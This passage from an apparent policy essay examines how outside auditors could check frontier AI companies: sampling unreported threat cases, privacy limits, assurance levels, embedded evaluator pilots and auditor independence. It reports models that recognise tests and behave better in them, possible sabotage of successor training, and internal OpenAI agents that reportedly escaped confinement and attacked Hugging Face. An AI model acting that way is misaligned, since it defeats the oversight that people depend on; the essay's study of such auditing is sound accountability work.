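If the auditor reads 300 unreported cases and finds nothing wrong, the company may still have missed many dangerous ones. If it had missed 95 among the 9,800 unreported cases, a random sample of 300 would contain none of them about one time in 20. By the usual 95% standard, the auditor therefore could not rule out 95 misses, which would be a miss rate of 35%.

| Unreported cases read, with no misses found | Misses the auditor still cannot rule out | Miss rate this would mean |
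|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 27 | 13% |
| 3,000 | 8 | 4% |
| 4,400 | about 4 | 2% |

To rule out five or more missed cases with about 95% confidence, an auditor has to review about 4,400 files, or 45% of the total. If there are five missed cases, each has a 55% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all five are left out is 0.55⁵, or about 5%.

If two people each spend 15 minutes on every file, reviewing 4,400 files takes 2,200 hours, a little more than one person's working year. A frontier developer could easily afford this. The loss of privacy is a more serious problem, since strangers would read thousands of people's private conversations, nearly all of them harmless. The auditor and the company should therefore decide beforehand how many misses they need to be able to rule out, and read no more files than that requires.

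### Reading more of the risky cases

An auditor can learn more from the same 1,000 files with *stratified sampling*, which means sorting the cases into groups and reading a larger share of the files in groups where misses are likely. An obvious way to sort the cases is by outcome, using the company's records.

| How the case ended | Cases | Files read | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
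| Investigated in depth but not referred | 300 | 300 | 48 | 48 |
| Account banned without an investigation | 1,500 | 300 | 6 | 30 |
| Dismissed as low risk | 8,000 | 400 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 9,800 | 1,000 | 55 | 98 |

The auditor read one in five of the banned accounts, so each miss found there counts as five. Each miss found among the dismissed cases counts as 20. Without this weighting, the estimated elusion rate would be 5.5% instead of 1%.

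The estimate is unchanged, but its margin of error is about a quarter smaller. The auditor has also found 55 people whom the company should have reported, up from 10, and some of them may still be dangerous. Van Rootselaar's June 2025 account, which staff had debated at length, would probably have been in the group that the auditor reads in full.

Auditors should read some of the dismissed cases even if they look safe. Finding one miss in 400 files is consistent with anywhere from one to about 110 misses among the 8,000. The company also decides which cases count as low risk, so if auditors never read those, a busy reviewer could get rid of an awkward case by dismissing it.

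### Chats that nobody flagged

Random sampling works on unreported cases because the software has already removed almost all the harmless chats, but it fails on chats the software never flagged. If one in a million of those contains a real threat, the auditor would have to read about three million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At two minutes each, that would take 100,000 hours, or a year's work for about 50 people.

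Auditors can narrow the search by reading chats that scored just below the threshold for a flag, where missed cases should be much more common. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems, and an auditor could check those decisions against chats on both sides of each threshold.

Another method is to run a second detector, built by someone else, and compare the results. Suppose the company's software finds 100 real threats, the second detector finds 80, and 60 are on both lists. The company's software found 60 of the second detector's 80, or 75%. If it catches 75% of all threats, the total is about 133, of which the two detectors together found 120 and missed about 13. But this calculation, unlike a test with planted conversations, assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Both may well miss the same carefully worded chats,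 in which case the true total is higher.

An auditor can also start from known attacks and work back to the company's records. For each attacker, the company checks whether the person had an account, what the software flagged and what staff decided. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 after two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes (PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). Both shootings would be obvious cases to trace. OpenAI found Van Rootselaar's second account in roughly this way, but only after the attack.

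Tracing back from an attack can show exactly where the threat was missed, even if no software noticed it. But it is a poor way to measure how often threats are missed, because attacks that a referral prevented tend not to be in the sample. Suppose 100 users plan attacks and the company refers 80 of them to the police, who stop 60. The other 40 carry out their attacks, including the 20 the company didn't report. Tracing those 40 attacks would suggest that the company misses half of all attackers, when it missed only a fifth.

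Including foiled plots would correct some of this bias. But the police may never search an attacker's phone, and they may arrest someone for another reason without learning about the chats.

### Deciding which cases deserved a referral

All these estimates depend on someone judging whether a case deserved a referral, and competent people will disagree. In *blind double review*, two people read each file without seeing the company's decision or each other's. If they were given only unreported cases, they would know what the company had decided, so the auditor should mix in some cases that the company referred.

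Suppose two reviewers each mark 10 of 1,000 files as deserving a referral, but only five files are on both lists. They agree on 99% of the files, but nearly all of that agreement is about harmless chats. They agree on only a third of the 15 files that at least one of them marked. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that allows for chance, would be about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

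A third, more experienced reviewer could settle the 10 disputed files, but the auditor should still report how much the result depends on them. If only the five agreed files were misses, the company would have missed about 49 cases in the whole pile, a miss rate of 21%. If all 15 were, it would have missed about 147, a rate of 45%. Disagreement between reviewers can therefore affect the estimate about as much as chance in which files were sampled. Reading more files doesn't reduce that disagreement, though clearer criteria might.

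Overcautious reviewers can greatly inflate the elusion rate when real misses are rare. If 10 files in 1,000 deserved a referral and a reviewer wrongly marks just 1% of the others, that adds about 10 false misses and doubles the measured rate. An auditor who says a company missed 200 dangerous people, when the real number is 100, could push it into reporting many harmless people.

Reviewers are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. Anyone reading Van Rootselaar's chats now knows what she did, and passages that might have seemed like fantasy in June 2025 look like plans. For less famous cases, the auditor can remove names and anything staff learned later, and mix cases that ended in violence with similar ones that did not. The auditor can also measure the bias by giving the same file to two groups of reviewers and telling only one group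 that the user later attacked someone.

It also helps to ask whether staff in each old case followed the rule in force at the time, and whether today's rule would require a referral. By OpenAI's account, the June 2025 decision followed the rule at the time, but today's rule would require a referral. If staff broke the earlier rule, the company has a problem with its staff or procedures. If they followed it but today's rule would require a referral, the company may have done nothing wrong under its own rule, but it may still need to call the police now.

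The best evidence for the first question is what staff wrote down when they decided. Sharon Bauer, a privacy lawyer whom Q107 quotes, hopes to learn whether OpenAI documented its reasons for not contacting the police. An auditor could learn what the reviewer noticed and overlooked from a short note made at the time, such as "describes shootings in detail, no sign of access to weapons". Without one, staff would have to reconstruct their reasons after the attack, when they too know what happened.

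### When an auditor finds a live threat

An auditor will eventually open a file about someone who still seems likely to hurt people. The person reading it should alert a named team at the company immediately, without first asking for a second opinion. Blind review and draft findings have to wait. The team should check that the case isn't one of the auditor's own planted tests.

The contract should say what happens next. For example, the company might have an hour to refer the case or explain why it won't. If the auditor still believes the danger is imminent, they should be free to call the police. Otherwise, an auditor bound by a confidentiality clause could learn of a planned shooting and not know whether they could legally warn anyone. The rules on disclosing personal information differ between countries, so lawyers need to settle this before the auditor opens the first file.

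The auditor should read the most serious cases early in the audit, whatever their age, because the person in an old case may still be a threat. Eight months passed between the ban on Van Rootselaar's account and the attack.

If the company refers a case only because the auditor found it, the case still counts as a miss. The auditor should also ask why staff missed it and whether they mishandled other cases for the same reason. If a reviewer dismissed a threat because of a bad translation, for instance, the company should recheck that reviewer's other cases in the same language. But auditors should not become a permanent extra step in the company's review process. They would then be checking their own work the following year, and staff might take less care because they expected someone else to catch their mistakes.

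### Objections from privacy

Some critics think companies should not be under pressure to report more users. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Robert Diab, a law professor in British Columbia, opposes a legal duty to report, arguing that AI companies lack the context to tell real threats from fiction or venting. Threat assessors normally consider a person's psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons, and still find the task hard. OpenAI had only Van Rootselaar's chats. Before the attack, police had been to her home several times over her mental health and had seized guns from the household, which were later returned to their lawful owner.

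Diab also expects that a legal duty would lead companies to report anything doubtful, leaving the police to sort through many false alarms. People who use chatbots to think through painful feelings might stop doing so. Diab thinks an independent agency that screened the reports would reduce the false alarms, but companies would still have to scan millions of private conversations to produce the reports.

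Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, shares the worry about corporate surveillance. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he warns that lower thresholds for reporting could expose users to police investigations "or worse", and that the same logic would extend to emails and text messages. He wants companies to disclose their standards for escalating a case and publish how many reports they make to the authorities each year. He argues that a company "should be judged based on its processes and whether it properly adhered to ...".

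An audit of unreported cases can't supply the missing context, because the auditor reads the same chats as the company's staff. The auditor can judge only whether the staff applied the rule sensibly to the information they had. The 98 missed cases in the example are therefore people the company should have reported, though most of them might never have hurt anyone.

Diab's facts can also support the opposite conclusion. OpenAI knew little beyond what was in the chats. The police had not seen those, but they knew about Van Rootselaar's illness and the guns, so a referral would have combined the two sets of information. It is unclear whether that would have prevented the attack, since the police had already intervened more than once. But a company's lack of context is a better reason to refer cases carefully than to refer none.

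Sometimes context is missing because the company left it out, and auditors can check for that. In a Brazilian case that Rijo describes, the authorities held a man for 54 days after OpenAI passed on chats in which he had allegedly discussed killing his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that investigators received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. An auditor could compare the referral with the full conversation to see whether it left out anything that mattered.

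Auditing could lead to more false alarms if auditors counted only misses. A company that sent all 10,000 cases in the example to the police would have a miss rate of zero, but more than 9,700 of its reports would be unnecessary. Auditors should therefore measure wrongful referrals just as carefully (in the example, 20 out of 200, or 10%). A company that had to publish both rates could not improve its record simply by reporting more people, which is an advantage over the legal duty that Diab opposes.

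Geist's proposal depends on something like this audit. Published standards and yearly totals would show what a company promises and how often it calls the police, but someone would have to read the cases it did not report to tell whether it "properly adhered" to its process in them. Diab prefers the voluntary arrangement that Solomon negotiated with OpenAI, which included re-examining past cases. An outside auditor would make that re-examination more credible without creating a new duty to report.

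The objection about surveillance is harder to answer. An audit of cases that staff have already read adds a few more readers but no new scanning. It still intrudes on the roughly 990 people in a sample of 1,000 who had done nothing to deserve a referral, most of whom will never know about it. Companies would also have to keep flagged chats long enough for auditors to read them, and stored chats can leak or be subpoenaed.

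The privacy objection is strong enough to rule out large random samples of chats that nobody flagged. Reading three million private conversations to find one threat would be a worse intrusion than almost anything the company does itself, so auditors should rely on planted tests, chats close to the threshold for flagging, and tracing back from known attacks. These methods could still lead to more surveillance, because a company that learns its software missed a threat will want it to flag more chats. If auditors also reported how many harmless users the software flags for each real threat it finds, the public could see the downside of the extra caution.

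## What auditors are allowed to see inside a company

An auditor can read unreported cases, like most other audit evidence, only if the company hands them over. Brundage and colleagues list 37 types of information that an auditor might use, from the public product to board minutes and casual conversations with employees. The most useful types fall into seven groups.

| What the auditor sees | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
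|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the product treats an ordinary user | Whether anyone at the company noticed a dangerous one |
| A model without its safeguards | What the model could do if the safeguards failed | Whether the safeguards work |
| Model internals (the numbers inside a model as it runs) | Signs that the model recognises a test or hides an ability | What those signs mean, since researchers can only partly interpret them |
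| Training and deployment logs | How the model behaved in ordinary work, and when the company tested it | Anything the company did not log |
| Case files | How staff handled users who seemed dangerous | Dangerous users whom nobody flagged |
| Decision records | Who approved a release, when and on what evidence | Arguments that nobody wrote down |
| Private interviews with staff | Where practice departs from policy, and which records to ask for | Whether the employee is right |

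An auditor who tests only the public product can't tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing to. If a chatbot refuses to answer any of an auditor's 50 questions about making a dangerous virus, but a version without safeguards answers 40 of them, only the safeguards are protecting the public, and someone who stole the model could remove them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to a version without safeguards when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI supplied the final model, this "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

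Internals and logs matter more as models get better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* calls this ability "evaluation awareness" and concludes that outside evaluators need deeper access because of it. If a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks when it detects no test, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, an evaluation would find misbehaviour in only 1% of tasks. An auditor who read logs of the model's ordinary work inside the company would find a rate much closer to 10%.

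An auditor can also draw the wrong conclusion about a company from a correct finding about one part of it. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". For example, the auditor might correctly find that the main chatbot is well protected but never learn about an internal model with much wider permissions. Or the company might loosen a filter the week after the auditor tested it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

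The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in what the auditor may see and for how long. The costs and dates below are rough estimates that Brundage and colleagues made in January 2026.

| Level | Time | Main access | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with some filters switched off; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
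| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to internals; samples of logs; decision records; interviews in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model, any record and all relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that for several independent teams, plus tamper-evident logs and checks of the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

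At AAL-1, the auditor mostly relies on what the company says. Such an audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but it can't show whether staff do what the company's documents say. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not call this an audit.

At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, repeating a sample of the company's own tests and confirming that the audited model is the one customers use. This should catch careless work and cherry-picked results. But the auditor still assumes that the company isn't deliberately lying and that the sampled areas are typical of the rest.

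An AAL-3 auditor can examine anything and should detect most attempts at concealment. AAL-4 is for readers who expect the company to use every resource it has to cheat. The paper's main example is a future agreement between the United States and China on AI safety, where neither side would trust the other's claims.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These might be companies that within the past year have produced a system no more than three months behind the best. They don't assign AAL-3 or AAL-4 to any class of developer.

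Auditors at the higher levels have to look for models that the company never mentioned. One method is to compare the computing power the company had with the amount its declared projects used. A company with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about 29 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the Illinois audit law starts to apply. That is 8% of a year's capacity, so the auditor has to account for more than 92% of the year's computing to rule out one hidden run of this size. With a million chips, the run would take about three days, and the auditor would have to account for more than 99%.

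Even AAL-4 has gaps. Its designers can't anticipate every new way of cheating, and a long-trusted encryption method may have an undiscovered flaw. An employee can also write a false entry in a tamper-evident log. The log only exposes later changes, because each entry carries a digital fingerprint that depends on the entry before it.

A more basic problem is that all four levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion rather than confidence that the model is safe. A company could hide nothing and still use a safety technique with a weakness that no one in the field knows about.

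### What tests of a finished model miss

Until recently, outsiders often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were still being tested inside the company attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

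Apollo gives three reasons why such tests fall short. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, for instance if the model sabotages the training of its successor. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring software covers every place where the model runs. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

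The concern that outside testers get access too late is hard to dispute, although some may see more than the finished product. OpenAI says it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. But an outsider who queries an early copy still can't see what other copies are doing in the company's own experiments.

It is less certain that embedded assessors, who work inside a company for weeks or months with agreed access, would have caught the attack. OpenAI's own employees had employee-level access, yet the California Attorney General alleges that the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), an opinion piece by three advocates for whistleblowers, says OpenAI failed to monitor the agents' reasoning even after catching them breaking out of confinement to work together. An outsider whose only job was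 to check the monitoring might well have asked why nobody was reading the agents' reasoning. Apollo stood to gain from this argument because it was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator when it made it.

### From the September pledges to the November pilot

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access "comparable to an employee's", which would let evaluators watch models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff. On September 12, OpenAI's Sam Altman called "employee-like access" a great idea. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised OpenAI would provide it too.

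On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms for those two groups. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the work with METR and Goodfire.

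| Assessor | Subject | Access | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models at several stages of training, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR sets priorities within the run; a second assessment, of monitoring, has preliminary agreement |
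| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; raw reasoning; selected tests; past transcripts | Six weeks from early December; no payment; one public report |
| Goodfire | Problems that appear inside a model during training | Model internals | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Auditors see far less than an employee does, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

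Transluce's six-week review of one subject is closest to AAL-1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, although its access to old transcripts and safety documents goes beyond that level. Apollo's four-month review, which included access to training data and some staff interviews, comes closer to AAL-2, but an AAL-2 audit also looks at the company's practices more broadly.

All four assessors are studying models and the software that monitors them. None is assigned to examine how OpenAI handles dangerous users, so the case files described in the previous section remain closed to auditors. The list of 37 types of information doesn't include these files either, though it covers system logs and users' complaints.

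### What OpenAI can hold back

OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access as the work goes on, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information.

Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is probably the most damaging restriction because, by Apollo's argument, such models may pose some of the worst dangers. If Transluce found that an unreleased model routinely deceived its testers, it could not tell the public.

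According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule makes some sense, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But it may keep a true and embarrassing statement out of the report if the only other evidence is in records Apollo can't access.

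In return, assessors may describe the restrictions. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm an employee's statement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In June, by contrast, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it.

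If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it raises the matter with its contact at the company, then with OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take concerns directly to the committee, which will receive the unredacted report. The committee is part of OpenAI's governance, though Transluce describes it as independent. Brundage and colleagues would send such disputes to an independent mediator.

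### The argument over scoped access

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is glad that the pilot exists. He calls the four assessors good picks and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. But he complains that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments it had signed in September, and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz sees this as an apparent retreat, though he hopes the pilot will lead to something better. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

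OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the company is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

A company can reasonably start by giving auditors limited access. An auditor investigating one training run doesn't need to see all the company's other work, and each extra person with broad access adds to the risk of a leak. METR also works inside Anthropic, so OpenAI might fairly worry about what a competitor could learn, even by accident.

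Narrow access works badly when the company chooses the limits, because an assessor can't ask for a record without knowing it exists. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". The accord asked companies only to partner with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI has done that, but it has not yet done what Altman promised.

### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give METR employee-like access. Six METR staff got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face.

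On November 5, METR published its first results, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined what Anthropic had said in August about the danger of AI doing AI research. METR had a private version of the company's report and a large amount of other non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outside access is meant to allow this kind of result, in which an auditor confirms one of a company's conclusions and publicly questions another.

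The public can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations.

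Anthropic gives its assessors wider access than OpenAI does, but it has similar power over what they publish. Readers of METR's assessment have to trust METR's judgement on uncertain evidence, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

### Talking to staff

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Koch, the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

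Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The letter says OpenAI was still writing its policies for that unprecedented work, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning readable, which the letter says senior people at OpenAI supported. According to Koch, Balesni says OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

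An executive had given Wang access to an email account for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. The letter says she later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, since OpenAI has not published its evidence. It may have had good reasons that it can't discuss. But the effect on auditing is much the same either way, because an employee who saw METR's contact lose his job without knowing exactly why has good reason to say as little as possible to the next outsider. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which it could do without conceding anything about the dismissals.

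The pilot's rules could make employees still more cautious. NPR reports that if someone who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees with something to report are the most likely to approach an outsider unasked, and they could not discuss it in any depth until their employer was involved.

Aircraft manufacturing has had the same difficulty. Boeing employees certified parts of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator before two crashes killed 346 people. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39% of these employees reported undue pressure from managers, and 29% feared consequences for raising safety concerns.

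An auditor can give employees some protection by choosing whom to interview, talking to many of them and keeping company representatives out of the room. If the auditor interviews 40 people and one mentions a skipped test, the company has 40 possible sources, instead of the one it would have if only that person had asked for a meeting. The auditor can then ask for the test log and cite it in the report, so that the finding doesn't depend on anyone's word.

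### Protecting secrets and users

Companies have real secrets to protect. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have had research stolen. But most ways of protecting such material make the auditor's work slower or less reliable, so the benefit of each has to be weighed against its effect on the audit.

The simplest way to protect a company's secrets is to have auditors work on site, using the company's computers. The Illinois law lets developers insist on this and forbid copies. The auditor then can't recheck a document months later and may not be able to use familiar tools, although Transluce has permission to use some of its own. The company might also see what the auditor searches for. Repeated searches for a cancelled test, for example, could reveal what the auditor will ask about next. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the computer systems auditors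 use on site to prevent the company from watching the tests, as well as prevent the auditor from taking secrets.

In a merger, lawyers sometimes use a *clean team*, a few people who may read the other side's confidential papers but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. An audit firm could likewise let two people see the details of how a model was trained. The rest of the team would have to rely on their account. If neither knew much biology, they might miss something in the training data that would alarm a biologist.

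A *secure enclave* is a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The company loads the model, the auditor loads the test questions, and only the agreed results come out, so neither side sees the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in real use. An enclave suits a fixed test much better than an investigation, because the auditor can't examine the model to find out why it gave a strange answer.

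Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors might be given an AI-written summary of material too sensitive to share at all. But if the company's own model writes the summary, the auditor is relying on the system being audited. Auditors should at least be able to check a random sample of the summaries against the full text.

Companies should redact records to protect users' privacy. Reviewers who judge whether a chat deserved a call to the police rarely need the user's name, and removing it also helps reduce hindsight bias. But removing too much can hide the failure. If the company deleted every telephone number, payment detail and device record, an auditor could not tell that two accounts belonged to one person, as two did in the Tumbler Ridge case. A better method is to replace each identifier with its own code, used wherever that identifier appears, so that the auditor can match the accounts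 without learning whose they are.

Redaction also fails when the private detail is the evidence. A threat against a real school is more serious than one against an imaginary school, and a reviewer who sees only a black bar can't tell which it is. If the company replaced the name with "a real school near the user", the auditor would be relying on the company's reading of the chat. A few reviewers should therefore be able to open the original of any case that depends on such a detail.

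Sometimes a company will still refuse to share material, and an auditor with no legal right to it can do little except count the refusal against the company. Brundage and colleagues say that if the company gives no adequate reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as established auditing standards allow. For example, if a developer would not show its record of who approved a release, the auditor would not assume that anyone had approved it.

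## Who chooses, pays and licenses the auditors

An auditor who counts a company's refusal against it is usually criticising a paying client. Under both the Illinois law and the EU's Digital Services Act, the company chooses and pays its auditor and can hire a different one the next year. OpenAI also chose the four assessors in its pilot.

Suppose an audit firm earns $500,000 a year in profit from a developer and hopes to keep the client for eight more years. If a damaging finding raised the chance of losing the client by 25 percentage points, it would cost the firm about $1 million in expected profit (0.25 × 8 × $500,000). The firm would therefore have a financial reason to avoid such findings even if the developer never threatened to replace it.

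A company can also get a lenient audit from honest auditors. Three firms might sincerely disagree about whether a promise to act "promptly" means within a day, three days or a week. A company that usually takes five days can hire the firm that allows a week, and pass.

An auditor that wants to keep a client can limit what it examines. Searching for undeclared models takes more staff than accepting the company's own list, so a firm that offers to search charges more. The auditor can also soften its wording, writing "the company could strengthen its testing procedures" instead of "staff skipped the test". It can also give up too early. If the company says a missing log will take a month to find, an auditor hoping for next year's contract has a reason to finish without it.

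People seldom notice this bias in themselves. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore describe an experiment in which professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were on average 30% more likely to approve its accounting than those who imagined working for someone else. The client was fictional and paid them nothing, so a real client might well have a larger effect.

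### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Some advocates expect an audit firm's reputation to keep it honest, but the risk of ruin did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The Transparency Coalition points out that a single case of fraud can destroy an auditor, as it did Andersen. In 2000 Enron paid the firm about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. In early 2001 Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist who had objected to its accounting, and Andersen took him off Enron matters.

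Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The following June a jury convicted its auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had almost ceased to exist. Thousands of its employees who had never worked on Enron lost their jobs, and the world's largest companies had four big audit firms to choose from instead of five. Given these consequences, regulators would hesitate to destroy another big audit firm.

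Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee. The act also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors must make the choice.

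### Whether inspections improved audits

Research on the PCAOB mostly suggests that its inspections improved audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors with clients listed in the United States, some of them based in countries that refused to admit the board's inspectors. Auditors in countries that admitted inspectors warned more often that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, so this comparison alone is not conclusive.

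Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) compared audit firms with one another over time. When inspectors criticised more of a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions about its clients' controls. The clients that received these opinions did have errors in their accounts, so the firms weren't just protecting themselves by criticising everyone. The firms' fees also rose. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) compared companies that the new oversight reached at different times. Investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once the oversight covered it, presumably because they trusted the figures more.

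These studies measure signs of better auditing, but none can show how many frauds the inspections prevented. In 2023, after two decades of inspections, inspectors still found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. That is a high share, even though inspectors pick risky audits and a deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, not that the accounts were wrong.

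Inspectors can also have conflicts of interest. Between 2015 and 2017 KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from former PCAOB staff who had joined the firm and a PCAOB official who hoped to join it. KPMG staff then reviewed and improved the files for some of those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 for this and for cheating on training exams.

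Nobody yet inspects AI auditors in this way. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage proposes a "PCAOB-for-AI" that could fine auditors, withdraw their accreditation and pay higher salaries than a government agency.

### Remedies and what they cost

Eight remedies would reduce a company's hold over its auditor, and each has a cost.

If a *regulator assigns the auditor*, the company can't choose a lenient one. Random assignment was one of four changes that together made auditors in Gujarat report far more truthfully. But the regulator may send an auditor who knows little about the company's main risk, or who also works for a competitor. Officials may also come under political pressure to send a friendly firm. Drawing at random from a list of qualified firms would prevent favouritism, but the list would need more than two or three firms.

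Developers could instead pay into a *common fund* that pays the auditors. Anthropic's policy proposals of June 2026, reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), suggest either government money or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. Someone then has to set the auditors' fees. If the fund pays a flat rate, an auditor earns most by doing as little as possible, so the fund also has to check the work. The fund does little good if the developer can still choose which auditor receives the money.

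A *fixed term* prevents the company from dismissing its auditor early without a good reason, and *rotation* prevents it from keeping the same auditor when the term ends. For the $500,000 client, a single term that the audit firm could neither lose nor renew would reduce the firm's expected cost of a damaging finding from $1 million to almost nothing. However, each change of auditor loses knowledge of the company. Italy makes listed companies change audit firms every nine years, and Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change. A new AI auditor would have to learn how an unfamiliar company trains and monitors its models, perhaps while the company was replacing half of those systems. Changing only the person in charge of the audit loses less knowledge, but the audit firm still has a financial interest in keeping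 the client.

A *ban on consulting* stops auditors from earning consulting fees from the companies they audit, as Andersen did from Enron, and from judging their own work. An organisation that designed a developer's biological weapons test should not audit whether the test is any good. But the people best able to audit such tests are often those who build them, and many might choose consulting over auditing if a ban stopped them from doing both.

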